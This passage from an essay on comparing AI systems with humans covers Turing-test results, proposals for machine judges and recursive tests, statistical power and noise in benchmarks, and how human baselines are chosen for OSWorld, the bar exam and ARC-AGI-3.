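The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona held up in both groups. Undergraduates picked it as the human 69% of the time, and Prolific participants did so 76% of the time. Jones and Bergen call this the first robust evidence that any system passes the original three-party test. Their claim seems fair for a five-minute conversation with interrogators who have no special training.

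The case for Llama is weaker. It won 49 of 108 games (45%) among the undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. If the games were independent, that result would fit a true win rate from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could tell a machine from a person. The interrogators could, but spotting ELIZA only shows that they could detect a large difference.

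The scores seem to be a poor measure of ability. The same model, GPT-4.5, scored twice as high with the persona as without it. GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, although GPT-4o can write working code and ELIZA only follows a script. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 no new abilities and told it to downplay some that it had, so passing with that prompt does not help us rank its intelligence. Jones and Bergen judge that crediting the prompt's writers rather than the model is "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train a model to behave as the prompt asks by default. That is reasonable if we want to know whether a system can pass.

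The experiment also gives some support to the second and third premises. When interrogators judged a witness to be human because it lacked some piece of knowledge, they tended to be right, so knowing too much can expose a machine. The models also did better when the prompt told them not to show wide knowledge. That improvement is only suggestive, because the persona also changed their spelling, punctuation and tone, and the experiment did not test these changes separately.

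Interrogators mostly did not try to set a lower limit on the machine's ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a model could have passed without doing any arithmetic. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, not a pass mark, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right only 77% of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came within seven points of Turing's figure.

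### Why 73% does not mean "more intelligent than people"

In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators chose which witness seemed more human. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so it fit their idea of a person better than the real people did. That idea seems to have had little to do with intelligence, since the reasons they gave most often were about style, such as a typo, and how smoothly the conversation went. Jones and Bergen say that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness.

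A perfect copy of a person would win 50% of games on average. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is in one sense less human than that, because reversing every verdict would have identified the machine correctly in 73% of games. The interrogators' choices therefore contained information about which witness was the machine, even though they usually chose wrongly. If people learned that the more stereotypically human witness was usually the AI, the same model might start to fail without becoming less able.

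Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game it won. I partly agree. ELIZA would probably not have reached 73% by using slang, and the model still had to follow the conversation and answer sensibly. But many systems of different abilities could do that, and among those systems the persona may matter more than any further ability. Jones and Bergen also chose GPT-4.5's persona themselves, after trying five prompts on seven models, so the 73% partly measures how well they had searched for a convincing one.

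### Replacing the judge and the human reference

The AI researcher Hernández-Orallo classes the Turing test as a "ceiling" task because its target is people and it cannot score anything beyond human level. He proposes replacing the human judges with machines and, wherever possible, no longer using people as the target of imitation.

The first repair is to use a machine judge, modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces imitations, such as fake photographs, while another learns to tell them from the real thing. The judge could choose each question based on the earlier answers, and improve as it learned which of its verdicts were wrong. One reason to use a machine is that people are easy to fool. In one test, human judges detected news articles written by GPT-3, an early language model, with only 52% accuracy, close to guessing.

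A better judge would make the test harder to pass by tricks, so a pass would show a higher minimum level of intelligence. But the machines that most resemble people would still score highest. In the example with the sums, a better judge might ask a hundred sums instead of ten. The machine that gets 90% of them right would then score even lower, while the flawless machine that makes human mistakes on purpose would still score 50% on the test.

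Hernández-Orallo's second repair, adversarial testing, deals with this more directly. A machine tester sets problems, and the system under test tries to solve as many as it can, with no person to imitate. The tester looks for the problems that reveal most about the system's ability, rather than trying to make it fail, which would be easy with impossible problems. The most revealing problems are usually those the system has about an even chance of solving. In information theory, the result of a problem with a 50% chance of success carries one bit of information, compared with about 0.29 bits on average when the chance is 95%.

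More able systems would then do better, and the rules would no longer give them a reason to make mistakes on purpose. But the tester would need a scale of difficulty that does not depend on how well people do, or the test would again be unable to measure ability above the human level. The tester would also have to produce suitable problems and check the solutions, which is easiest when checking takes much less skill than solving. Anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze, however hard the maze was, but judging a translation of a poem may take about as much skill as translating it. Hernández-Orallo leaves open how intelligent the tester must be.

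A test that involves no people has no human baseline, so comparing a system with the median adult would still require giving people the same problems.

### Recursive Turing tests

A recursive Turing test would keep imitation but replace people with machines arranged in levels. Systems that do well at one level become either the judges at the next level or the systems that candidates there have to imitate. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, formally defines the idea and credits it to earlier work by Sanghi and Dowe.

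A single test has four parts: a population *D* of programs, a candidate *B*, a judge *C* and a set of rules *I* for the conversation. The testers draw a program *A* at random from *D*, and *B* tries to imitate it. In the simplest version, *A* and *B* both receive the same string of zeros and ones and each gives an answer. *B* then sees *A*'s answer before the next round. The judge only checks whether the answers match, and *B*'s score is the share of rounds in which they do. Simple programs are more likely to be drawn. A program whose shortest description is *K* bits long has a weight of 2^(−*K*), so a program that takes 10 bits to describe is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as one that takes 20.

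The recursion then goes as follows:

1. Start with a population *D*₀ of programs.
2. Test each candidate against many programs drawn from it, and average the candidate's scores.
3. Form a new population *D*₁ in which programs with higher averages are more likely to be drawn.
4. Repeat with *D*₁, and so on.

If this works, each population is more intelligent than the last, and a candidate's position no longer depends on how closely it resembles people.

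Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that in general no computer could carry out the full procedure, and that even a version that uses samples and shortcuts is impractical. They suggest using ratings like those of chess players instead. Systems would meet in pairs and gain or lose points according to the result. This would make the test feasible, but the ratings would be meaningful only if success at imitation correlated with intelligence.

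There are reasons to doubt that the Turing test ranks intelligence. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that some unintelligent programs are harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. For example, a program that only prints a long list of random digits from its memory would be very stupid, but no candidate could predict the next digit without having seen the list. The paper also discusses matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to choose the same side of a coin as the other, who tries to choose the opposite side. A player who chooses at random wins half the rounds in the long run against any opponent, however clever.

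It would be more informative to test whether each system can pass for the other. If only one can, it is plausibly the more able. Turing considered one direction in 1950, when he remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would "make a very poor showing" because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. If a machine can imitate a person's arithmetic mistakes but the person cannot match the machine's accuracy, the machine is better at arithmetic.

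Testing whether each system can pass for the other gives a clear order only when one dominates the other. A machine might fail French's question about dry leaves while a person fails at the sums, and then neither could pass for the other. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also warn that the results may not form a consistent ranking, since a system with a very low rating might imitate one with a very high rating better than the high-rated system imitates it. Testers could rank people this way only if people also took the test as candidates.

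## How small a difference a test can detect

If people and machines answer the same questions and testers simply mark the answers, more able test-takers should score higher. But scores contain noise, so the test can fail to distinguish test-takers of nearly equal ability. The noise comes from the choice of questions, variation between runs of the same model, questions that resemble one another, the small number of people tested and errors in the answer key. A test's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference it will usually detect (by convention, 80% of the time).

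### The choice of questions

The questions in a test are a sample of those its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from an unseen "super-population", since we usually care about the skill more than about those particular questions. Suppose a system would answer a share *p* of all such questions correctly. Its score on *n* independent questions then has a standard error (the standard deviation of the score over repeated tests with fresh questions) of

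√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a system can answer half of all questions, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so testers put an interval of ±9.8 points around it. With 400 questions the interval is ±4.9 points, because halving the error takes four times as many questions.

When two test-takers answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their errors add. The number of questions each of them needs is

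*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of cases where there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

| True scores | Independent questions needed per side |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
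| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

Many tests of advanced AI are far too small to detect the differences in the lower rows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the examples of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, and MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. When scores are near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 9 points with 500 questions on each side and about 23 points with 75.

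In small tests, even the interval is unreliable. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title), which guarantees that averages follow a bell curve only when the sample is large. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a system answers every question correctly, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the interval has no width.

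They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed score *p* and *z* = 1.96 runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A system that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly then gets an interval from 84% to 100%, and one that answers 7 out of 10 correctly gets 40% to 89%. Miller recommends the usual formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. Another common method, the bootstrap, estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that most versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that missed the true value too often, even with about 50 data points.

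For an IQ test with a reliability of 0.95, higher than the 0.9 in the earlier example, the standard error is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, so two people must score about 9 points apart before the difference is statistically clear.

Comparing one test-taker with the population average is easier, because a large sample fixes the average at 100 with little error. The score then has to differ from 100 by only about 6.6 points, but that is still more than the 4.5 points used earlier for "slightly above" average. A machine could score at the 66th percentile on this excellent test and still not be clearly better than the average person.

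### Variation between runs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word.

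If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 9 runs of each (2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2²). A 1-point difference takes four times as many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports almost the same figures, 9 and 36, from an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, who warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

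Scores on long tasks seem especially prone to vary between runs, because an early choice affects everything that follows. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got very different scores in three attempts at the same personnel task. A developer can exploit this variation by publishing only the best run. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the model's true mean.

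Repeated runs cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this error data noise, and the variation between runs prediction noise. Miller combines the two in one formula for the variance of a score:

(*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

*V* is the variance in the system's chance of success across questions, *W* is the average variance between runs on the same question, and *K* is the number of runs. In Miller's example, the system's chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, this gives the following errors.

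| Runs per question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| No limit | 2.9 points |

Most of the benefit of repeating a test comes from the first few runs, and after that it is better to add questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At a lower temperature, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly may always get it right, and a model that had a 40% chance may always get it wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions increases from 1/12 to 1/4. The error is then as large as with one ordinary run, and repeating the test no longer reduces it.

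### Related questions

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but many tests include several questions about the same text. A system that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. If each group has *m* questions and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, a test of *n* questions is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 1,000 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the test is only as informative as about 270 independent questions.

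Miller measured the effect on real tests with models from Anthropic, where he works. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. It rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so testers have to calculate the correction for each test.

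Miller calculates these "clustered" standard errors by adding up how much the results within each group vary together. This method works well with many groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives unreliable intervals in small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate at every test size they tried.

### People and answer keys

Asking more questions does not make up for testing too few people. Suppose people's true scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 25 people then has a standard error of 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.9 points, even if each person answers an unlimited number of questions. Detecting that a machine is 0.3 standard deviations from the human average takes about 87 people, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 785. Both figures assume that testers know the machine's true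 score exactly.

Estimating a percentile takes still more people. If a machine outscores 50 people in a random sample of 100, its percentile in the whole population could be anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th, which is nearly the whole range from slightly below the median to slightly above it.

Errors in the answer key also make differences harder to detect. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, and correct answers to those questions are always marked wrong, true scores of 50% and 55% become 45% and 49.5%. Detecting the difference then takes about 1,930 questions per side rather than 1,560.

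Errors do more damage if they affect people and machines differently. XLANG Lab, the group behind the computer-use test OSWorld, describes such errors in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The test includes some impossible tasks, which a system should identify as such. The lab had classed changing the background in a code editor as impossible, but AI models found an extension that did it and were marked wrong. An error like this could make a machine score lower than people who never thought of the extension. A larger test with the same kind of mistake would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

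### A real case: GPT-5.4 and OSWorld

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model completed 75.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The tasks are mostly short pieces of computer work, such as editing a spreadsheet or duplicating slides. The human figure comes from the original paper, *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues. They gave 369 tasks to computer science students who had not used the software before. The students' exact success rate, 72.36%, matches 267 successes in 369 attempts.

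For GPT-5.4, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/369), or 2.25 points. The 95% interval is ±4.4 points, from 70.6% to 79.4%, which includes the human score. Many testers leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, as XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* allows, but the interval for the remaining 361 is almost the same. The interval may be slightly too wide. No whole number of tasks out of 369 or 361 comes to 75.0%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or gave partial credit, and either would reduce the error.

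The human score is also uncertain, by ±4.6 points. GPT-5.4 leads by 2.6 points, with an interval from −3.7 to +9.0 if we treat the two results as independent. The true difference could therefore favour either side. Detecting a lead of this size reliably would take about 4,400 tasks per side.

Since the students and the model attempted largely the same tasks, a paired analysis might narrow the interval. But the lead would be statistically clear only if the correlation between their results were above about 0.8, which seems unlikely because students and the model often fail for different reasons.

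Most people who hear that a model has surpassed human performance on computer tasks will take this as a claim about such tasks in general. OpenAI could answer that it is claiming only a better score on these particular tasks. The error from choosing questions would then disappear, leaving only random variation between runs and between students. If OSWorld scores vary between runs as much as SWE-bench Verified scores do, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run has an interval of ±2.9 points and an average of four has ±1.5. Four runs could therefore put the model clearly above the students' recorded score, though other students might have scored differently.

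The tasks have also changed since the students took the 2024 version of the test. In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a revised version that addressed about 300 reported problems but kept the old human figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the revision changed most of the task instructions and the programs that mark the results.

Even a few repairs could reverse the result. Suppose 15 of the 369 tasks were impossible to pass in 2024 and XLANG Lab has since fixed them. The students passed 267 of the other 354, or 75.4%. If they did equally well on the repaired tasks, they would be slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. We don't know how many tasks changed in this way, but 15 seems plausible, because Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks after the revision. In one, the answer key gives 24.93 where Epoch AI calculates 25.27.

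Settings can affect scores more than any of this. The earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when OpenAI let it see the screen at its original resolution. That 9.3-point gain is more than three times GPT-5.4's lead over the students.

The evidence does not establish whether GPT-5.4 is slightly better or slightly worse than the students at such work, but it is enough to establish larger differences. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3%, about 25 points below the students, and neither sampling error nor 15 repaired tasks could explain a gap that large.

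The successor test may be less precise. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. If each task counts only as a pass or a fail, a score near 73% has an interval of about ±8.4 points. Longer tasks are more like real work, but they make large tests and large human samples much more expensive.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "equal"

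The interval for GPT-5.4's lead includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the model is at human level. If a person gets 10 of 20 questions right and a machine gets 14, that difference isn't significant either, although a true gap of 20 percentage points would be very large. A test with too few questions could make almost any system look equal to people.

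Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person who claims equality. Testers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the system is worse than people by more than the margin, and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

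The 90% interval for GPT-5.4's lead over the students on OSWorld runs from −2.7 to +8.0 points. It includes zero and extends past +5, so the scores show neither that the two differ nor that they are within 5 points of each other.

Showing equality takes a large test. If a system's true score exactly equals a fixed baseline of 75%, an 80% chance of confirming this within ±3 points requires

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,800 questions

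The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, and 1.282 replaces the earlier 0.84 because the interval could now miss on either side. If the system is really 1 point above the baseline, the test needs about 2,900 questions, because the interval has less room on that side. If the human score comes from an independent test of the same size, each test needs about 3,600 questions instead of 1,800.

An equivalence test can count two scores as equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ±10 points. All 12 models it tested for equivalence counted as equally good in both languages, although four of them showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. That margin may be reasonable for checking a translated test, but it is too wide for finding the human level. With the same margin,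 GPT-5.4 would count as equal to the OSWorld students.

The choice of margin can decide whether a test shows equivalence. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used ratings on a five-point scale to compare two systems that adjust sound. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, just inside the chosen margin of ±0.25. With a margin of ±0.2, the same ratings would not have shown equivalence. Testers should therefore set the margin before they see the results.

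*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 test items to check whether its system, built on GPT-5.3-chat, matched other models to within ±5 points. The system matched GPT-5.2 within that margin but Claude Opus 4.6 only within ±7, so the paper claims only near-parity with Opus. The paper also warns that each system was run only once, so its intervals leave out the variation between runs.

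Some researchers base the margin on how much people differ. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) examines whether a language model can replace one of several people who label data, and takes its margin from the usual variation in agreement between groups of human labellers. This approach makes sense if the aim is to replace a person without anyone noticing, but careless labellers would widen the margin and make it easier for the machine to pass.

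We can tell "at human level" from "slightly above" only if the margin is smaller than the difference we mean by "slightly". If that difference is 0.3 standard deviations and people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin has to be below 3 points.

### How to reduce the noise

A test can detect a smaller difference when both sides answer the same questions, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. Testers can subtract one side's score from the other's on each question and calculate the error from these differences. This reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sides' scores, which measures how much they tend to find the same questions hard.

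In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 questions. Miller assumes that repeated runs or direct access to the models' probabilities have removed all variation between runs. He also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, from which he miscalculates the variance per question as 1/9. His formula gives 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions. Under the same assumptions, the formula gives the following numbers for other designs.

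| Design | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one run each | about 4,360 per side |
| Same questions, one run each | about 3,630 |
| Same questions, ten runs each | about 1,020 |
| Different questions, no variation between runs | about 1,450 per side |
| Same questions, no variation between runs | about 730 |

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by only a sixth when each side has one run, but by half when there is no variation between runs. Testers should therefore combine pairing with repeated runs, since averaging them reduces that variation. People cannot attempt a question afresh once they have seen it, so the nearest human equivalent is to give each question to several people.

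Pairing may help less when one side is human. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to succeed on the same questions, but a person and a model may overlap less. If their results are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the error. If each tends to fail where the other succeeds, pairing shows that the error is larger than the usual formula suggests.

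Adaptive testing needs fewer questions because it suits each one to the test-taker, asking a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. As in Hernández-Orallo's adversarial tests, the aim is to ask questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of answering correctly. In a common statistical model of test scores, one such question gives about as much information as five that the test-taker has a 95% chance of answering correctly. But adaptive testing gives the person and the machine different questions, which loses the benefit of pairing. It also needs difficulty ratings that hold for both of them.

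These numbers all apply to a single faculty. Burnell and colleagues want to rate systems on ten, with an estimate of the uncertainty for each. Suppose a system is truly above the human median on all ten, by just enough that each test has an 80% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests show it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions for every faculty.

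## Who the machine is compared with

The students who set OSWorld's human baseline of 72% had not used the software before. People who edit spreadsheets every day would probably have completed more of the tasks, and GPT-5.4's 75% might then have counted as below human level. The right comparison depends on whom the baseline should represent.

### What moves a baseline

Testers who recruit people also decide how much to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow and what to tell them. Each choice can change the human score while the machine's score stays the same. Suppose a group of accountants completes 55% of a set of spreadsheet tasks with 20 minutes per task, 70% with an hour, and 85% if a colleague also checks the work. A machine that completes 70% could then be above, at or below the accountants' level, depending on the conditions they worked under.

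*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives no human baseline because a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading. There is no agreed standard for any of these. Instead, the benchmark defines a pass by what the work requires, and estimates how long a person would need for each task. This suits a firm that wants to know whether an agent's spreadsheets are usable, but it doesn't show whether the agent is better or worse than a typical modeller, since many modellers might also fail.

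Pay and instructions affect how hard people try. Someone paid a flat fee loses no money by giving up on a difficult question, and someone who doesn't know that speed counts has no reason to hurry. A low human score may therefore reflect low effort rather than low ability.

Testers can at least report which human baseline they chose. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims that a model outperforms people. Their checklist covers a baseline's design, recruitment, testing, analysis and publication.

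*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, is more specific. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference. These details let readers see what the machine was compared with, though they don't make the comparison fair.

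### When people disagree with the answer key

Full marks on a benchmark are not a reliable substitute for a human baseline, because people may disagree with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks about subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, and gave them to 117 participants from Prolific. Participants rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of choosing an answer. On average, their responses agreed with the answer key only 69.7% of the time.

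| Benchmark | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Typical social situations | 68% |
| Supportive language | 45% |

Guessing would give 50% on supportive language. One statement, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is unsupportive according to the answer key, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

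A model that scores 73% on irony is therefore level with the average participant, not 27 points below human level. A score of 90% is harder to interpret. The model may understand irony better than most people, or it may have learned what the people who write answer keys tend to think.

The exact figures depend on the method. Ying and colleagues had to convert slider positions into right and wrong answers, and the same people might have agreed with the key more often if they had simply picked an option. They also chose subjects on which people reasonably differ, whereas in arithmetic, disagreement with the key would usually be a mistake. But the human level would still be the score people actually get, whether they fall short of 100% because they make mistakes or because the key is wrong.

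### Two changes of comparison group

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass to practise. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez kept the reported score but changed the comparison group. The 90th percentile matched figures from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and these repeat test-takers score lower than test-takers in general.

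| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th |
| July test-takers | below the 69th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd |
| People who passed | about 48th |

The same score can thus place GPT-4 far above the median or slightly below it, depending on the comparison group. Martínez estimated that its essay score alone would put it at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. The last row gives the closest comparison with qualified lawyers, although the exam tests only part of what lawyers do.

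The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, addresses a different problem, which is that experts specialise. A virologist who works on influenza may know little about the methods used for other viruses, so a general virology exam would favour a model that has read about all of them. Each expert therefore answered questions from their own speciality and could use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had been given.

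This is much better evidence of superiority than a win on a general exam, because the experts answered questions in areas they knew. But the comparison covered only written answers, so it does not show that o3 could have guided someone through the laboratory work.

### ARC-AGI-3: the games and the players

ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, comes with an unusually detailed human baseline. The benchmark consists of 135 small computer games without instructions. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what these actions do, work out the goal and reach it.

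The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the test, has published 25 games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

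ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 participants from the general public, while the paper gives the number as 486. They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They attempted about nine games each. The testers asked them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30.

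Every human result comes from a participant's only attempt at a game they had never seen, because the aim was to measure how people learn a new game rather than how well they play a familiar one. Participants could restart the current level but not return to completed ones. People and models received the same short prompt and the same list of available actions, and ARC Prize told neither that this was an ARC test.

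The sample includes only people who could get to a San Francisco testing centre and wanted to, so it is not a random sample of adults. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote on the forum Hacker News that a large fraction of them were unemployed or under-employed. He contrasted them with the PhD-level experts who set the baseline for many other AI tests.

The pay may have affected the results. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before the testers would have stepped in. Many participants seem to have given up rather than run out of time, and a bonus larger than $5 might have kept some playing. ARC Prize excluded a small group who had apparently misunderstood the incentive and rushed through the games with little effort.

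ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. ARC Prize revised or left out games that did not meet this standard. A game that only one person in ten can solve would still have about a 26% chance of passing with ten players. The claim therefore does not mean that a typical person would solve all the games.

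In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

### How the score works

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs, compared with a human baseline for each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

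level score = (baseline actions / actions used)²

and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions used | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, so the last row shows roughly the lowest score a model can get for completing a level.

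Later levels count for more. In ARC Prize's example of a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. A model that completes only the first four levels can score at most 66.7% on that game, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average over all games.

In a discussion on the forecasting site Manifold, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, one commenter criticised the squaring as part of an effort to make the test as hard as possible. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defends it as a way to separate systems close to human efficiency from much less efficient ones. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as people would get half the marks, which the paper considers too generous. Chollet adds that the score should discount brute force, and that a measure used in robot navigation inspired the formula.

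Squaring is fair in the sense that it does not change which of two systems ranks as more efficient on a level they both complete, but it makes the percentages easy to misread. A model that completes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores 63%, and many readers would take that to mean it is 63% as good as a person.

A model could also score a total of 63% in five-level games by using only about 3% more actions than the baseline on the first four levels and never finishing the fifth. This model plays almost as efficiently as people until it gets stuck, whereas the first model is a little less efficient than the baseline at everything. Only the scores for separate levels can distinguish the two.

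### Which median?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. The Decoder explained that the best result was left out to exclude exceptional performances while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. Each level's score was capped at 100%, so being faster than the baseline earned no extra credit.

On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found that luck could decide results under the old rule. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach however well they played afterwards. It had also found that someone could beat the baseline by a wide margin on nearly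 every level and still score below 100% because of one bad level.

One Manifold commenter described such a case. The player used 469 actions over eight levels, 19% fewer than the baseline total of 577, but did worse than the baseline on a couple of levels and scored only 76.6%. The comment is anonymous, but we would expect this score under the old rule, where good levels could not make up for bad ones.

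ARC Prize says that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Replacing the second-best player with the median may have mattered so little partly because the median includes only players who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, using 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. ARC Prize ranks these four and takes the "upper median", which is third place, so the baseline is 60 actions. Someone who matches the baseline is therefore third out of ten, well above the median participant, who didn't finish the level and would have scored zero.

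The public data show how much this varies between games. The last column assumes that ARC Prize applied its rule to all the players in its table.

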